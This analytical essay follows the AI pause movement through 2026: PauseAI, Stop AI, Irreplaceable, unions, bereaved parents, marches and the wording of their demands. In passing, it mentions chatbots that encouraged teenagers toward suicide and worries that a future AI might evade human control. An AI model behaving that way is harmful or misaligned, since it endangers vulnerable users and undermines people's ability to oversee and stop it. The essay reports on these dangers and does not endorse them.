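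The teachers' union was more closely involved. Its president, Randi Weingarten, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text after months of conversations with Tegmark. She told Nguyen that the institute's outlook resembled her union's guardrails for using AI in schools. She thought teachers could press lawmakers about child safety on their own, but that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in. This is a good reason for a union to sign, but it would apply equally if the Declaration didn't mention superintelligence.

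Parents RISE! signed the same general text, so the unions and parents' groups accepted, in spirit, a conditional ban on superintelligence. Such a ban goes further than the artists' statement of 2024, but it is not a call to stop training today's most powerful systems.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed in April that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme who now works for Humans First, told Nguyen that the guests had quickly agreed, for example, that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI should not become a legal person. But Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, complained that technology executives were no longer even fazed by an existential threat to humanity. He also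 raised inequality and the psychological effects of living online, so at least one ally from outside AI safety had added the older fear to his own.

In the institute's own poll, support for the two causes differed less than the message tests might suggest. Of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proved safe. Extinction had come last when researchers asked which messages would move people to act, but people can support a ban on superintelligence in a poll and still do nothing to bring it about.

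The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, under the slogan "Protect What's Human". It is also PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. Leicht had warned that opponents would dismiss a popular movement as manufactured if AI safety donors paid for it. The institute had convened the coalition, advertised its message and funded a protest group.

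### From a child's death to a halt on training

The pause groups were late to bring children into their arguments. PauseAI's first press release in 2023 did not mention them, and Elmore's list of coalition members in 2024 did not include parents. At the London march in February 2026, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their children. PauseAI's press release quoted a spokesperson for its partner, Pull The Plug, who said politicians were giving AI the power to "hurt children". The demand for a pause came from PauseAI itself.

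Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK had tried to connect the two a month earlier. *The story of AI might be this* (Miller, 2026) begins with Sewell Setzer, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, who died by suicide in February 2024 after talking to a Character.AI companion chatbot for ten months. Miller wrote that nobody at the company wanted Setzer to die. Engineers train a neural network on vast amounts of data, and it behaves in ways that nobody designed and that its makers may discover only after it has hurt someone. Since 2022, AI companies had faced lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation, and had hired many researchers, yet chatbots still encouraged suicide. Miller concluded that controlling AI is an unsolved scientific problem, and asked how companies that can't reliably control a chatbot will control a system more capable than any human.

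Garcia gave a different explanation. "The goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit," she told a Senate subcommittee in 2025, as Futurism's *Safety Last* reports. If she is right, ordinary care might have saved her son, and his death is better evidence of the company's priorities than of the limits of science. Miller, however, thought that companies had every reason to fix the problem and would have done so by now if they knew how. Both explanations could be partly true. But a parent who believes Garcia's will want courts and regulators to punish careless companies, whether or not she also accepts Miller's.

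A company can also protect children without solving the scientific problem. Character.AI's newly introduced age restrictions, if they work, keep a 14-year-old safe from the chatbot even if its makers understand it poorly, but no such measure would protect anyone from a superintelligence.

Miller wrote that "the same flaws" could cause a catastrophe for civilisation. Both dangers may well arise because training produces behaviour nobody chose. But a chatbot can do terrible harm by going along with a desperate user, while a system would need far more ability to escape human control, because it would have to pursue a goal while people tried to stop it. Setzer's death therefore supports the claim that companies release systems they can't fully control, but adds little to the case that a later system could overpower its makers.

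Even Miller called for mandatory testing rather than a pause. He wanted governments to make companies submit their most powerful models for testing before release. He complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it, despite having signed a commitment on early access, and he noted that 60 parliamentarians had objected. Testing suits both causes, because the same institute could check a model for dangerous advice to teenagers and for signs that it might evade control. The Declaration also asks for tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts.

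The halt PauseAI proposed in October 2024 covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would probably have left Setzer's chatbot on the market. It could still protect children from future AI companions that might be much better at winning their trust. It might also free researchers to repair existing products, but companies would keep competing for users with the models they already had, and Garcia blamed that kind of competition.

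### What bereaved parents were asking for

Parents had their own campaign, which started with social media. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes how Garcia told her son's story on a video call to other grieving parents, most of whom blamed apps such as Instagram. One of them was Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter had died in 2022 after meeting a man on Instagram who gave her fentanyl. Early in 2025 Arnold and nine other families founded Parents RISE!, and families who blamed chatbots later sought the group out.

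In March 2026 the parents protested on Capitol Hill for a stronger version of the Kids Online Safety Act. They wanted Congress to make companies take steps to prevent the most serious harms to children and identify minors who lied about their age. In April, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), families who said chatbots had harmed their children wrote to leading senators on two committees. They asked for strict safeguards as the senators prepared to work on the GUARD Act, a bipartisan chatbot bill. They did not ask anyone to stop training AI in either case.

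The parents came closest to the pause groups in December 2025, when they learned that lawmakers were trying to block state laws on AI. They went to Washington and projected "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art. PauseAI had campaigned against a similar proposal earlier that year. Both groups needed states to remain free to pass AI laws, even if they wanted different ones.

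Garcia, Arnold and Bogard had spent three days at a conference with Elmore, and Arnold's organisation signed the Declaration. Beyond that, there is little sign that bereaved parents worked with PauseAI or Stop AI, and no parents' group appears to have endorsed a pause. The Future of Life Institute did more of the practical work on child safety. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute to prepare a course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

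### "AI is not just coming for your job"

PauseAI focused much more on jobs. By June 2026 its national chapters were running a joint campaign called *AI is not just coming for your job*. Its leaders said openly that worries about jobs were an accessible way to start a conversation about extinction.

PauseAI's campaign page begins with the prediction "AI is coming for your job". As evidence, it quotes OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Stop AI had also quoted in 2025. The page lists lawyers, designers, radiologists, translators, drivers and several other occupations, and adds every job that requires a screen.

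Quoting the companies is effective because readers can't easily dismiss their words as activists' exaggeration. But the quotes only show what the companies are trying to do, not whether they will succeed, and the campaign is vulnerable when executives change their predictions. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that in May Sam Altman slightly softened his predictions about jobs. The same article contains a safer argument for PauseAI, that employers already use AI to justify cutting labour costs, whether or not it can do the work.

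Next, under the heading "Job loss is only the tip of the iceberg", PauseAI discusses AI systems that help decide who gets hired or fired, who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail, and what children learn. It complains that nobody fully understands these systems or answers for them. It then argues that the laboratories want AI to surpass people at everything, including building more powerful AI, and that their researchers don't know how to control such systems. It adds that many leading scientists have warned of human extinction, and only then asks for a pause.

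The argument is weakest where it moves from jobs to automated decisions. PauseAI calls both products of "the same race", but a bank can turn down a loan with fairly simple software that has nothing to do with the race to build AGI, and a pause would leave that software running. The passage probably helps keep readers who care about fairness, but someone who came because of a bail algorithm would find nothing in the demand that addresses it.

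PauseAI had a more direct argument from job loss to extinction but only partly used it. Meindertsma and Barten's 2023 argument begins with the point that a system that can do any job on a computer can also do AI research. A worker who accepts that AI might replace him has already accepted that first step. PauseAI instead put several unrelated complaints, including ones about loans and bail, between job loss and extinction.

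PauseAI also overstated its support when it called the warning of extinction "the position of the people building the technology", because only some of those people hold it.

PauseAI's argument begins with jobs and comes to extinction later, which matches what the message tests had found and reverses the order in Stop AI's press release of October 2024. PauseAI was open about where the argument was going. The words "not just" in the title signal that there is more to come, and PauseAI told readers plainly that this was "not a campaign to save any one job".

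PauseAI still wanted companies to pause development of the most dangerous systems until they had shown outside evaluators that the systems were safe. But the campaign left out PauseAI's earlier condition of democratic control, so workers who joined because of their jobs would have no say in when the pause ended. Once independent evaluators certified that a model would never deceive or harm anyone, its maker could sell it to the claims handler's employer.

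### The coalitions PauseAI promised

PauseAI said its chapters were building coalitions with unions, student groups, parent associations, healthcare workers and creative industries. They were also collecting stories from workers, students, parents, patients and creative people, meeting politicians, and preparing a global day of action for the summer.

The French chapter was the most active. PauseAI's leaders reported in June that the chapter had recruited six partner organisations, gathered more than 70 personal accounts, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. *Le Monde* covered the chapter's published survey. The leaders did not say whether any of the partners was a union or a parents' association, or whether the partners backed a pause or only the campaign against job losses.

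No national union, parents' association or creative organisation appears to have joined the campaign elsewhere. The outcome of the day of action is also unclear. The French demonstrations had taken place by June, and PauseAI does not seem to have published a turnout or a list of partners for a global event after that. The organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of money in October.

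Mills Rodrigo found in December that many American unions still saw reasons to back the AI industry despite the predictions of job losses, partly because AI companies employ people in construction. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides of the campaign against data centres. A pause would protect a claims handler whose job AI threatens, but an electrician who wires data centres might lose her next contract, since companies that can't train larger models need fewer of the largest sites.

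The AFL-CIO represents both kinds of worker, which probably helps explain why its Tech Institute asked for bargaining rights, which are useful to everyone, rather than a halt. Jacobin argued that construction unions could still make common cause with opponents of data centres, because growing public hostility to AI puts them in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits as conditions of building.

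PauseAI might do better with union members than with their leaders. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who embraced AI faced resistance from their members. Elmore's 2024 coalition had grown this way, through individual members of SAG-AFTRA. A few dozen members can come to a protest without a union vote, but they can't bring the union's money, lobbyists or name.

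Outside the jobs campaign, pause activists kept to their original demand. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) is an attendee's account of an event with lobbying training, meetings and a protest. The attendee came away more favourable to PauseAI, partly because the group's commitment to nonviolence and a treaty seemed more reasonable than expected.

### Two marches in San Francisco

Michaël Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a campaign that asked for less than a treaty and did not open with jobs or children. Nearly 200 people joined its first march in March 2026, walking from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026). They included academics, former employees of AI laboratories, and members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, which asks people to give up or cut down on AI tools.

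The organisers wanted the leading companies to commit publicly to a simultaneous pause. They complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause under certain conditions and that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments. None of the companies responded in public. Goldman reports that Stop AI also joined the march, even though it wants a permanent ban on AGI rather than a temporary pause.

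The attack on Sam Altman's home in April brought scrutiny to PauseAI and Stop AI, which both condemned it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing peaceful campaigners with violent ones. Stop AI said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

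In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) described the second march, on 11 July, as a walk from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's with a marching band and a crowd in "the low hundreds". That estimate is too rough to show whether the campaign had grown since March, and neither march was clearly larger than the one in London.

The main demand had barely changed from the one PauseAI made in London. In Sloan's version, the head of every major laboratory must publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Dada's account of the March protest also includes a call, which Sloan does not mention in July, for companies to promise a pause if the risks became too great.

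As in London, a company could make this promise and keep training. Suppose two laboratories each promised to pause if the other did. If both kept training, neither would have broken its word, because the other never paused. The promises make a joint pause possible, but something else has to start it, such as a treaty that sets a date. If each promise depended on every other major laboratory in the world pausing, a single refusal would release all the others.

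Anthropic had already come close to what the marchers wanted. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The institute expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers did too and if systems existed to verify that they had. This was not a commitment, and nobody had built the verification systems. Still, the marchers could cite a specific sentence and ask the company to remove the conditions, which was a more concrete request than a demand for "responsible AI".

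Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came to this one because it had a definite objective that the companies could conceivably meet. Sloan was less worried about extinction than many of the marchers. Sloan's stronger reasons for wanting a pause were that nobody fully understands the technology, that it has profound effects on the economy and on people's minds, and that society needs time to make sense of it. Sloan thought businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist, so a pause need not mean giving them up.

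Sloan is therefore the kind of ally Elmore had hoped for in 2024, someone who wants the same pause for a different reason. The narrow demand in San Francisco attracted Sloan, a newcomer, whereas the mixed programme in London had annoyed the marcher who came out of concern about extinction. These are only two people's reactions, and others may have stayed away from San Francisco because the demand did not address their own complaint.

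One supporter who invited AI company employees to the July march expected nurses, artists and climate advocates to attend, along with people worried about child suicide and data centres' water use. But the supporter told the employees that the protest was about a conditional pause, because advanced AI might make human labour worthless, concentrate power and cause a catastrophe. The supporter argued that employees would be especially valuable because, unlike artists, they could say that they build these systems and still want their companies to slow down.

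Nobody reported how many nurses or artists came, but by October National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race were both partners in Irreplaceable's walkout.

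## September to December 2026: the walkout and the winter marches

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned the public that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI's chapters had spent the summer telling people that AI would take their jobs. Within a week of Coxon's warning, PauseAI UK was talking about extinction outside Downing Street, and a new American coalition soon put extinction at the top of its appeal.

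### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies on 8 September of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for ways its safety methods could fail, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Two days later Leo Gao, a safety researcher who had spent five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".

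PauseAI had put the same number, from a survey of AI researchers, on a placard in Brussels in 2023. In 2026 it came from a named employee whose job was to look for such dangers.

Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, according to Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition to Congress that a member of the public wrote on 10 September. The petition put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade, about four years away, at more than 10%, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. It had 1,577 of the 2,000 signatures it was then seeking. Because the petition asked for regulation, people who wanted companies to keep training under stricter rules could also have signed it.

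*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had come to its first protest in 2023. He said the group had grown steadily until Coxon spoke out and "suddenly the message clicks".

This doesn't fit well with the message tests, in which extinction came last in both the United States and Britain. Participants in those tests read a short text written for a study, whereas in September people heard the warning from employees of the companies concerned, one of whom had quit over it. Who gives the warning may matter more than which harm it describes. Researchers could check by showing people the same warning attributed to a campaigner, a current employee or someone who had just resigned.

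Foot noted that news stories about AI agents hacking companies had appeared at the same time, so Coxon wasn't the only reason people signed up. Signing up online is also easy, and the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many newcomers had first worried about their jobs or their art.

PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. Miller told Foot that he thought 10% was somewhat optimistic if companies didn't pause. He said, "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." He thought this was easier than what climate campaigners want, because nobody would have to use less energy. That is true for people content with today's chatbots, but someone hoping for a medical breakthrough from a future model would be giving something up.

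IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put the danger in its headline but described the campaigners' aim as stronger safeguards for advanced AI. The campaigners had again led with extinction and shared the platform with no partner organisation, but their demand to stop could still reach readers as a demand for safeguards. Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, answered for the government in similar terms, telling the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that day that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with other countries on guard-rails. Although she was addressing the annual meeting of Britain's unions, the remarks Foot quotes were about national security and public safety.

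PauseAI's volunteers kept talking to people with other worries. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in October, profiles Laiba Rehman, who had paused an astrophysics degree to volunteer for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Rehman believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and says she cries about it a few times a week. Huck's reporter, Ginnia Cheng, moves from her story to redundancies at Microsoft and Barclays, artists whose work companies have scraped, and badly paid workers who label training data. Cheng herself connects these complaints to Rehman's. She describes PauseAI as wanting a halt to AGI until effective regulation is in place, but omits its condition that somebody must first know how to make such systems safe.

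### Irreplaceable before and after September

Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Most of them had taken up AI after working on other causes, whereas PauseAI's founders started with AI and then sought people from other causes.

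In August, Irreplaceable opened its appeal with technology executives who say AI can do people's jobs and raise their children better than they can. It then turned to children's safety and electricity bills, and only after that mentioned that the companies admit to building "a doomsday machine". It promised to win a say in how AI gets used, a stake in the economy it creates, and a slowdown, by which it meant preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks.

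Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* set out a timetable for this. In 2026 the group would recruit people who were already angry about data centres, bills, layoffs and what AI was doing to their children. In 2027 it would bring together unions, parents, nurses, faith leaders and climate groups to agree on a federal programme. In 2028 it would press election candidates to endorse that programme, and in 2029 it would push the new president and Congress to act on it. By 1 January 2030 the United States would have a "legal wall" against developing AI that endangers humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended much the same order after their message test.

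The group did not keep to its timetable. By October it was demanding an immediate freeze and calling a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October.

| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | Jobs, children and electricity bills | Insiders' warnings that AI could kill everyone |
| What should happen to AI development | Stop systems that pose existential risks | Freeze AI |
| When | By 2030 | Now |

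Irreplaceable introduced its case for the walkout with seven quotations, all from 3 to 14 September. Five came from people who worked at Anthropic or OpenAI or had just left, including Coxon, Hubinger and the two chief executives, and two came from senators. None mentioned jobs or art. Irreplaceable then wrote that the people building AI say it could kill everyone, and that companies are already "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities". That list did not mention children, who had been prominent in August.

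The timing of the quotations makes Coxon's influence hard to doubt. The coalition had planned to spend years on familiar grievances, but it made extinction its top issue within about two months of its launch.

Irreplaceable quoted industry insiders to show that the danger was real. As in PauseAI's jobs campaign, this made the message harder to dismiss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman said society must avoid losing control of the future to AI. Neither called for the freeze that the walkout demanded. A company could slow down without stopping, and Altman's words are consistent with training larger models more carefully, so Irreplaceable had to make its own case for a freeze.

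Irreplaceable also mentioned extinction and everyday harms in one sentence, promising that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI companies' profits. An illustrator, a neighbour of a data centre and Rehman could each find their own concern in that list. Elmore had made a similar appeal in 2024.

### What a freeze would stop

"Freeze AI Now" is short enough for a placard but leaves out what should stop and when it could start again. The organisers' other descriptions include only some of this detail.

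Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes the demand as a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about the technology. KQED reported that activists wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a notice for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a week before the walkout, states the demand most exactly. It says participants would help organise a walkout demanding that companies pause AI development "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits".

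This is a demand to stop, unlike the 2024 artists' statement or a call for citizens' assemblies. It also offers people who care about present harms something that PauseAI's June campaign did not, because the workshop's version would not lift the freeze without a plan for sharing the benefits. If researchers learned how to control very powerful systems but Congress had agreed on nothing for the workers those systems would replace, the freeze would continue. The claims handler from the earlier example would have a say in when his employer could buy the new model.

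Under the same wording, a freeze could also end too early for people who fear extinction. Congress could write a safety plan, set up an oversight board and pass a tax to share the gains before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence. PauseAI wants training to stay stopped until someone knows how. Both demands would start with the same freeze, but a year later they might differ on whether training could resume.

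It's also unclear which AI development would stop. Unlike PauseAI in 2024, the walkout's organisers seem to have set no threshold and exempted no narrow systems. A literal freeze on all AI development would stop work on software that finds tumours in scans, and perhaps on repairs to a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice. Most supporters probably didn't intend that, but an opponent could reasonably ask whether the freeze would cover such work.

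Irreplaceable compared its walkout to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. That campaign is a better model for PauseAI's treaty than for a national AI freeze, because it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way each could verify. An American AI freeze without a treaty would leave laboratories in other countries free to continue, the outcome Leicht had warned about in March.

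The demand was also reaching Congress. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A few weeks earlier, though, Axios had reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the subject.

### The partners, and who was missing

Irreplaceable named 22 partner organisations four days before the walkout. Few came from the groups that pause activists had found hardest to win over.

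| Kind of organisation | Partners |
|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers and institutes | None |
| Affected groups | National Nurses United |
| Left-wing and climate campaigners | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen, Women's March, Make the Road States, UltraViolet and nine others |
| Groups already campaigning on AI's largest risks | Evitable, Stop the AI Race |
| Harder to place | Everyday People, Humans in Control, Generation Common Good, Center for Organizing |

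National Nurses United is the most significant partner listed. No national union had previously put its name to a demand to halt AI development, which was the title of this event. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute had not gone that far in March. But nurses have more immediate reasons to distrust AI, such as hospitals using it to decide staffing, and the union's listing as a partner on a web page doesn't show which meaning of "freeze" its leaders had accepted.

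Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, comes closest to the AI ethics camp because it campaigns about how companies behave now. But it is not a research institute, and its support is not evidence of the views of DAIR or AlgorithmWatch, neither of which was a partner.

Fifteen of the 22 were political or climate campaigns with AI as one of several targets. They can reach students, immigrants and women's groups that PauseAI never could, but they can also shift to other issues more freely. An organisation that had protested about immigration raids in the spring and AI in October might return to immigration in November without being seen as breaking a promise.

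PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI were not partners in the walkout. This is surprising for PauseAI, which is among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and whose members would have agreed with at least the first half of Irreplaceable's appeal. The walkout also lacked the Declaration's best-known supporters from affected groups: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Parents RISE!. No artists' organisation took part under its own name, even though "stealing our work" came first among the present harms. With a freeze as the main demand, these groups either stayed away or were not invited.

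### Fifty cities and two dozen people

Activists rallied across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", according to KQED. In San Francisco, about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race also spoke.

That is roughly one protester for each partner organisation. In March, Stop the AI Race had drawn nearly 200 people to a march in the same city, with a narrower demand and far fewer partners. The comparison is a little unfair because the walkout was on a Tuesday and Irreplaceable had concentrated on universities. Still, it is much easier for an organisation to lend its name to an event than to get its members to leave work.

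The figure of 50 may count campuses as well as cities. On 16 October, Irreplaceable listed 22 sites, including 19 campuses and three community walkouts in Leesburg, New Orleans and Portland, Maine. Five of the campuses were in or near Boston, and Boston 25 News reported that students from the area would all gather outside the Massachusetts State House. Counting by campus would have turned that one rally into five walkouts. The list can't disprove the figure of 50, however, because it was incomplete. It omitted San Francisco and the New York campuses where students walked out.

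If 50 places had each drawn as many people as San Francisco, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some places drew more. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Boston, where seven universities and colleges were expected to take part, may have had the largest crowd. A national turnout of several thousand would have been a good result for a group two months old, though far short of Central Park.

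Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics, computer science and social sciences, told News 12 he worried that AI would take coding and other entry-level jobs before graduates could apply for them. Zoe Marks, also a senior, complained that people could no longer write a basic essay without AI. A freshman at Fordham University called the technology dangerous and unregulated. None of the students who spoke to News 12 mentioned extinction.

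A freeze might help Dolinsky and the claims handler, but the chatbots Marks complained about would stay on sale. Irreplaceable had begun with concern about extinction, but the people who came talked about work and school. Three students are a tiny sample, and a local reporter may have preferred quotes about graduate jobs, but the signs in San Francisco were not about extinction either.

According to *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, the MIT workshop likewise concentrated on labour, democracy and inequality, and its organisers recruited for the walkout on that basis. The Boston speakers planned to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Local organisers evidently felt free to choose their own reasons as long as they kept the demand. That made the walkout closer to Elmore's idea of one pause for many causes than the London march in February had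 been, since each group there brought its own demand.

Coverage of the demand was also clearer. All three local reports used "freeze" in their headlines. But News 12 went on to describe the students as wanting guardrails and stronger regulation, which is a milder demand, and KQED's photo caption did much the same.

### The charge of manufactured protest

A month before the walkout, a conservative blog gave a hostile account of the protests that followed Coxon's resignation. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, wrote that "a small but vocal contingent" had marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September to demand an emergency response to the AI race. The post covered events in San Francisco, Bellevue (near Seattle) and Poland, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

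Leicht had predicted this line of attack a year earlier, and opponents could cite funding such as the Future of Life Institute's support for PauseAI. Irreplaceable was also a professional operation, with job vacancies, a donation page and a plan running to 2030.

But T-shirts and robots are poor evidence that the protest was manufactured. They show that somebody prepared for the day and spent some money, as unions and climate groups also do. A protest is manufactured in a more serious sense if its participants are paid to come or its organisers hide who is behind it. Irreplaceable's small turnout in San Francisco suggests that money had not bought a crowd. It fits a different criticism better, that the organisers had claimed to speak for far more people than they could mobilise.

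Sceptics in Britain alleged that the warnings were a marketing ploy by AI companies or a move in the rivalry between the United States and China. Miller told Foot that it was "totally understandable" for people to suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt". He said he wished it was a hoax, but that many of the world's top scientists agreed about the risk.

His answer deals with whether the danger is real, but not with some ethics researchers' older complaint that such warnings benefit the companies. Coxon's conduct is a better answer to that complaint, because a company gains little when someone resigns and accuses it of gambling with people's lives. The statements by Altman and Amodei are more open to suspicion. Both men were still running companies that sold AI, and Irreplaceable had given them space at the top of its appeal.

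Irreplaceable replies in its plan that the public's anger is "already here" and that the group's job is to turn it into political power. Local fights over data centres began well before the group existed, which supports the claim that the anger was already there. But those residents were angry about water and bills, which doesn't show that the public was demanding a freeze before anyone organised a campaign for one.

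### A longer list in San Francisco

On 14 November, marchers in San Francisco made several demands, unlike the walkout, which had made only one. These included an end to making AI smarter and bans on its use in schools and by the military. It isn't clear who organised the march.

A permanent ban on AGI, which Stop AI wants, would meet only part of the first demand, because companies could still make their models smarter as long as they stopped short of AGI. PauseAI's proposed halt would come closer to meeting it while it lasted. Neither would take chatbots out of classrooms or AI out of weapons, so governments would need separate laws for those.

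A list like this is more honest about what a halt can't do than a slogan is. A teacher who wants AI out of her school can find her demand on it without having to believe that a pause will solve the problem. But the list also lets a politician grant the school ban, claim to have listened and do nothing about the laboratories. Under Elmore's scheme, that wouldn't have counted as a concession.

### Two London marches, two weeks apart

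PauseAI and Pull The Plug, which had been partners in February, held separate events in London. PauseAI rallied on 21 November, and Pull The Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at the November rally at around 1,000 and noted that PauseAI described it as its largest so far. Anadolu had reported only hundreds. The lower figure is safer because Mills writes for a small website and doesn't explain where the higher one came from.

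How much Coxon seems to have helped depends on the size of the crowd. At the growth rate PauseAI UK had claimed, protests would have grown from about 60 people outside Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025 to a little over 300 by November 2026. A crowd of a few hundred would have matched that trend, and the surge of sign-ups in September would have added little. A crowd of 1,000 would have been about three times the trend. Even then, if "tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of the people who signed up would have come.

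According to Mills, PauseAI demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. If so, the group had restored the condition of democratic control that it dropped from its jobs campaign in June, and its demand was stronger than the one it made at the February march. Nobody else was on the platform to make a different demand, and the marcher who spoke to Anadolu talked about existential risk and superintelligence.

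Pull The Plug did not mention extinction when it called its own march, although in February its website had mentioned experts' fears that AI might go "rogue". It wrote about misinformation, surveillance, data centres, stolen copyright and pressure on public services, and said these were hurting women, racialised people and trans people most. It again denied being anti-AI and asked for binding citizens' assemblies. People who signed up on its form could choose to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. There was no bloc for AI safety, artists or parents, so a PauseAI supporter would have had to tick "Other".

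Mills reported that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Speakers and guests included Duncan McCann, who leads technology work at the Good Law Project, a British legal campaign group, and the activist Daze Aghaji. According to Mills, the marchers demanded immediate state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", a slogan that fits PauseAI better than a group that denies being against AI.

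Kumar's (2026) report for a Telugu news site in India, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, gave more attention to jobs. Protesters there feared that AI would reduce employment and widen inequality, and they objected to large companies making the decisions. Neither Kumar nor Mills mentioned a call for a pause at the December march.

| March | Organisers | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug | Probably 200 to 500 | Executives' support for a pause; citizens' assemblies |
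| 21 November | PauseAI | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI |
| 5 December | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Binding citizens' assemblies; regulation of AI and data centres |

Neither group seems to have explained in public why they marched apart, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Pull The Plug invited "any and all organisations" worried about AI's effects, so PauseAI could have joined. The simplest explanation is that neither group needed the other any more. In February PauseAI had gained a much larger crowd by sharing the day. After September it could draw hundreds by itself, and a joint march would have made its message somewhat less clear without adding many people. Pull The Plug had a new partner in Extinction Rebellion, which shared its interest in data centres and citizens' assemblies.

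The complaints of February's two disappointed marchers may also have influenced the decision to hold two events. Separate events avoided annoying people like them, but the groups also lost the chance for an illustrator to hear Maxime Fournes speak, or for a PauseAI volunteer to spend an hour at a table with people who were mainly worried about something else.

Pull The Plug had scheduled a people's assembly for after the December march to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.
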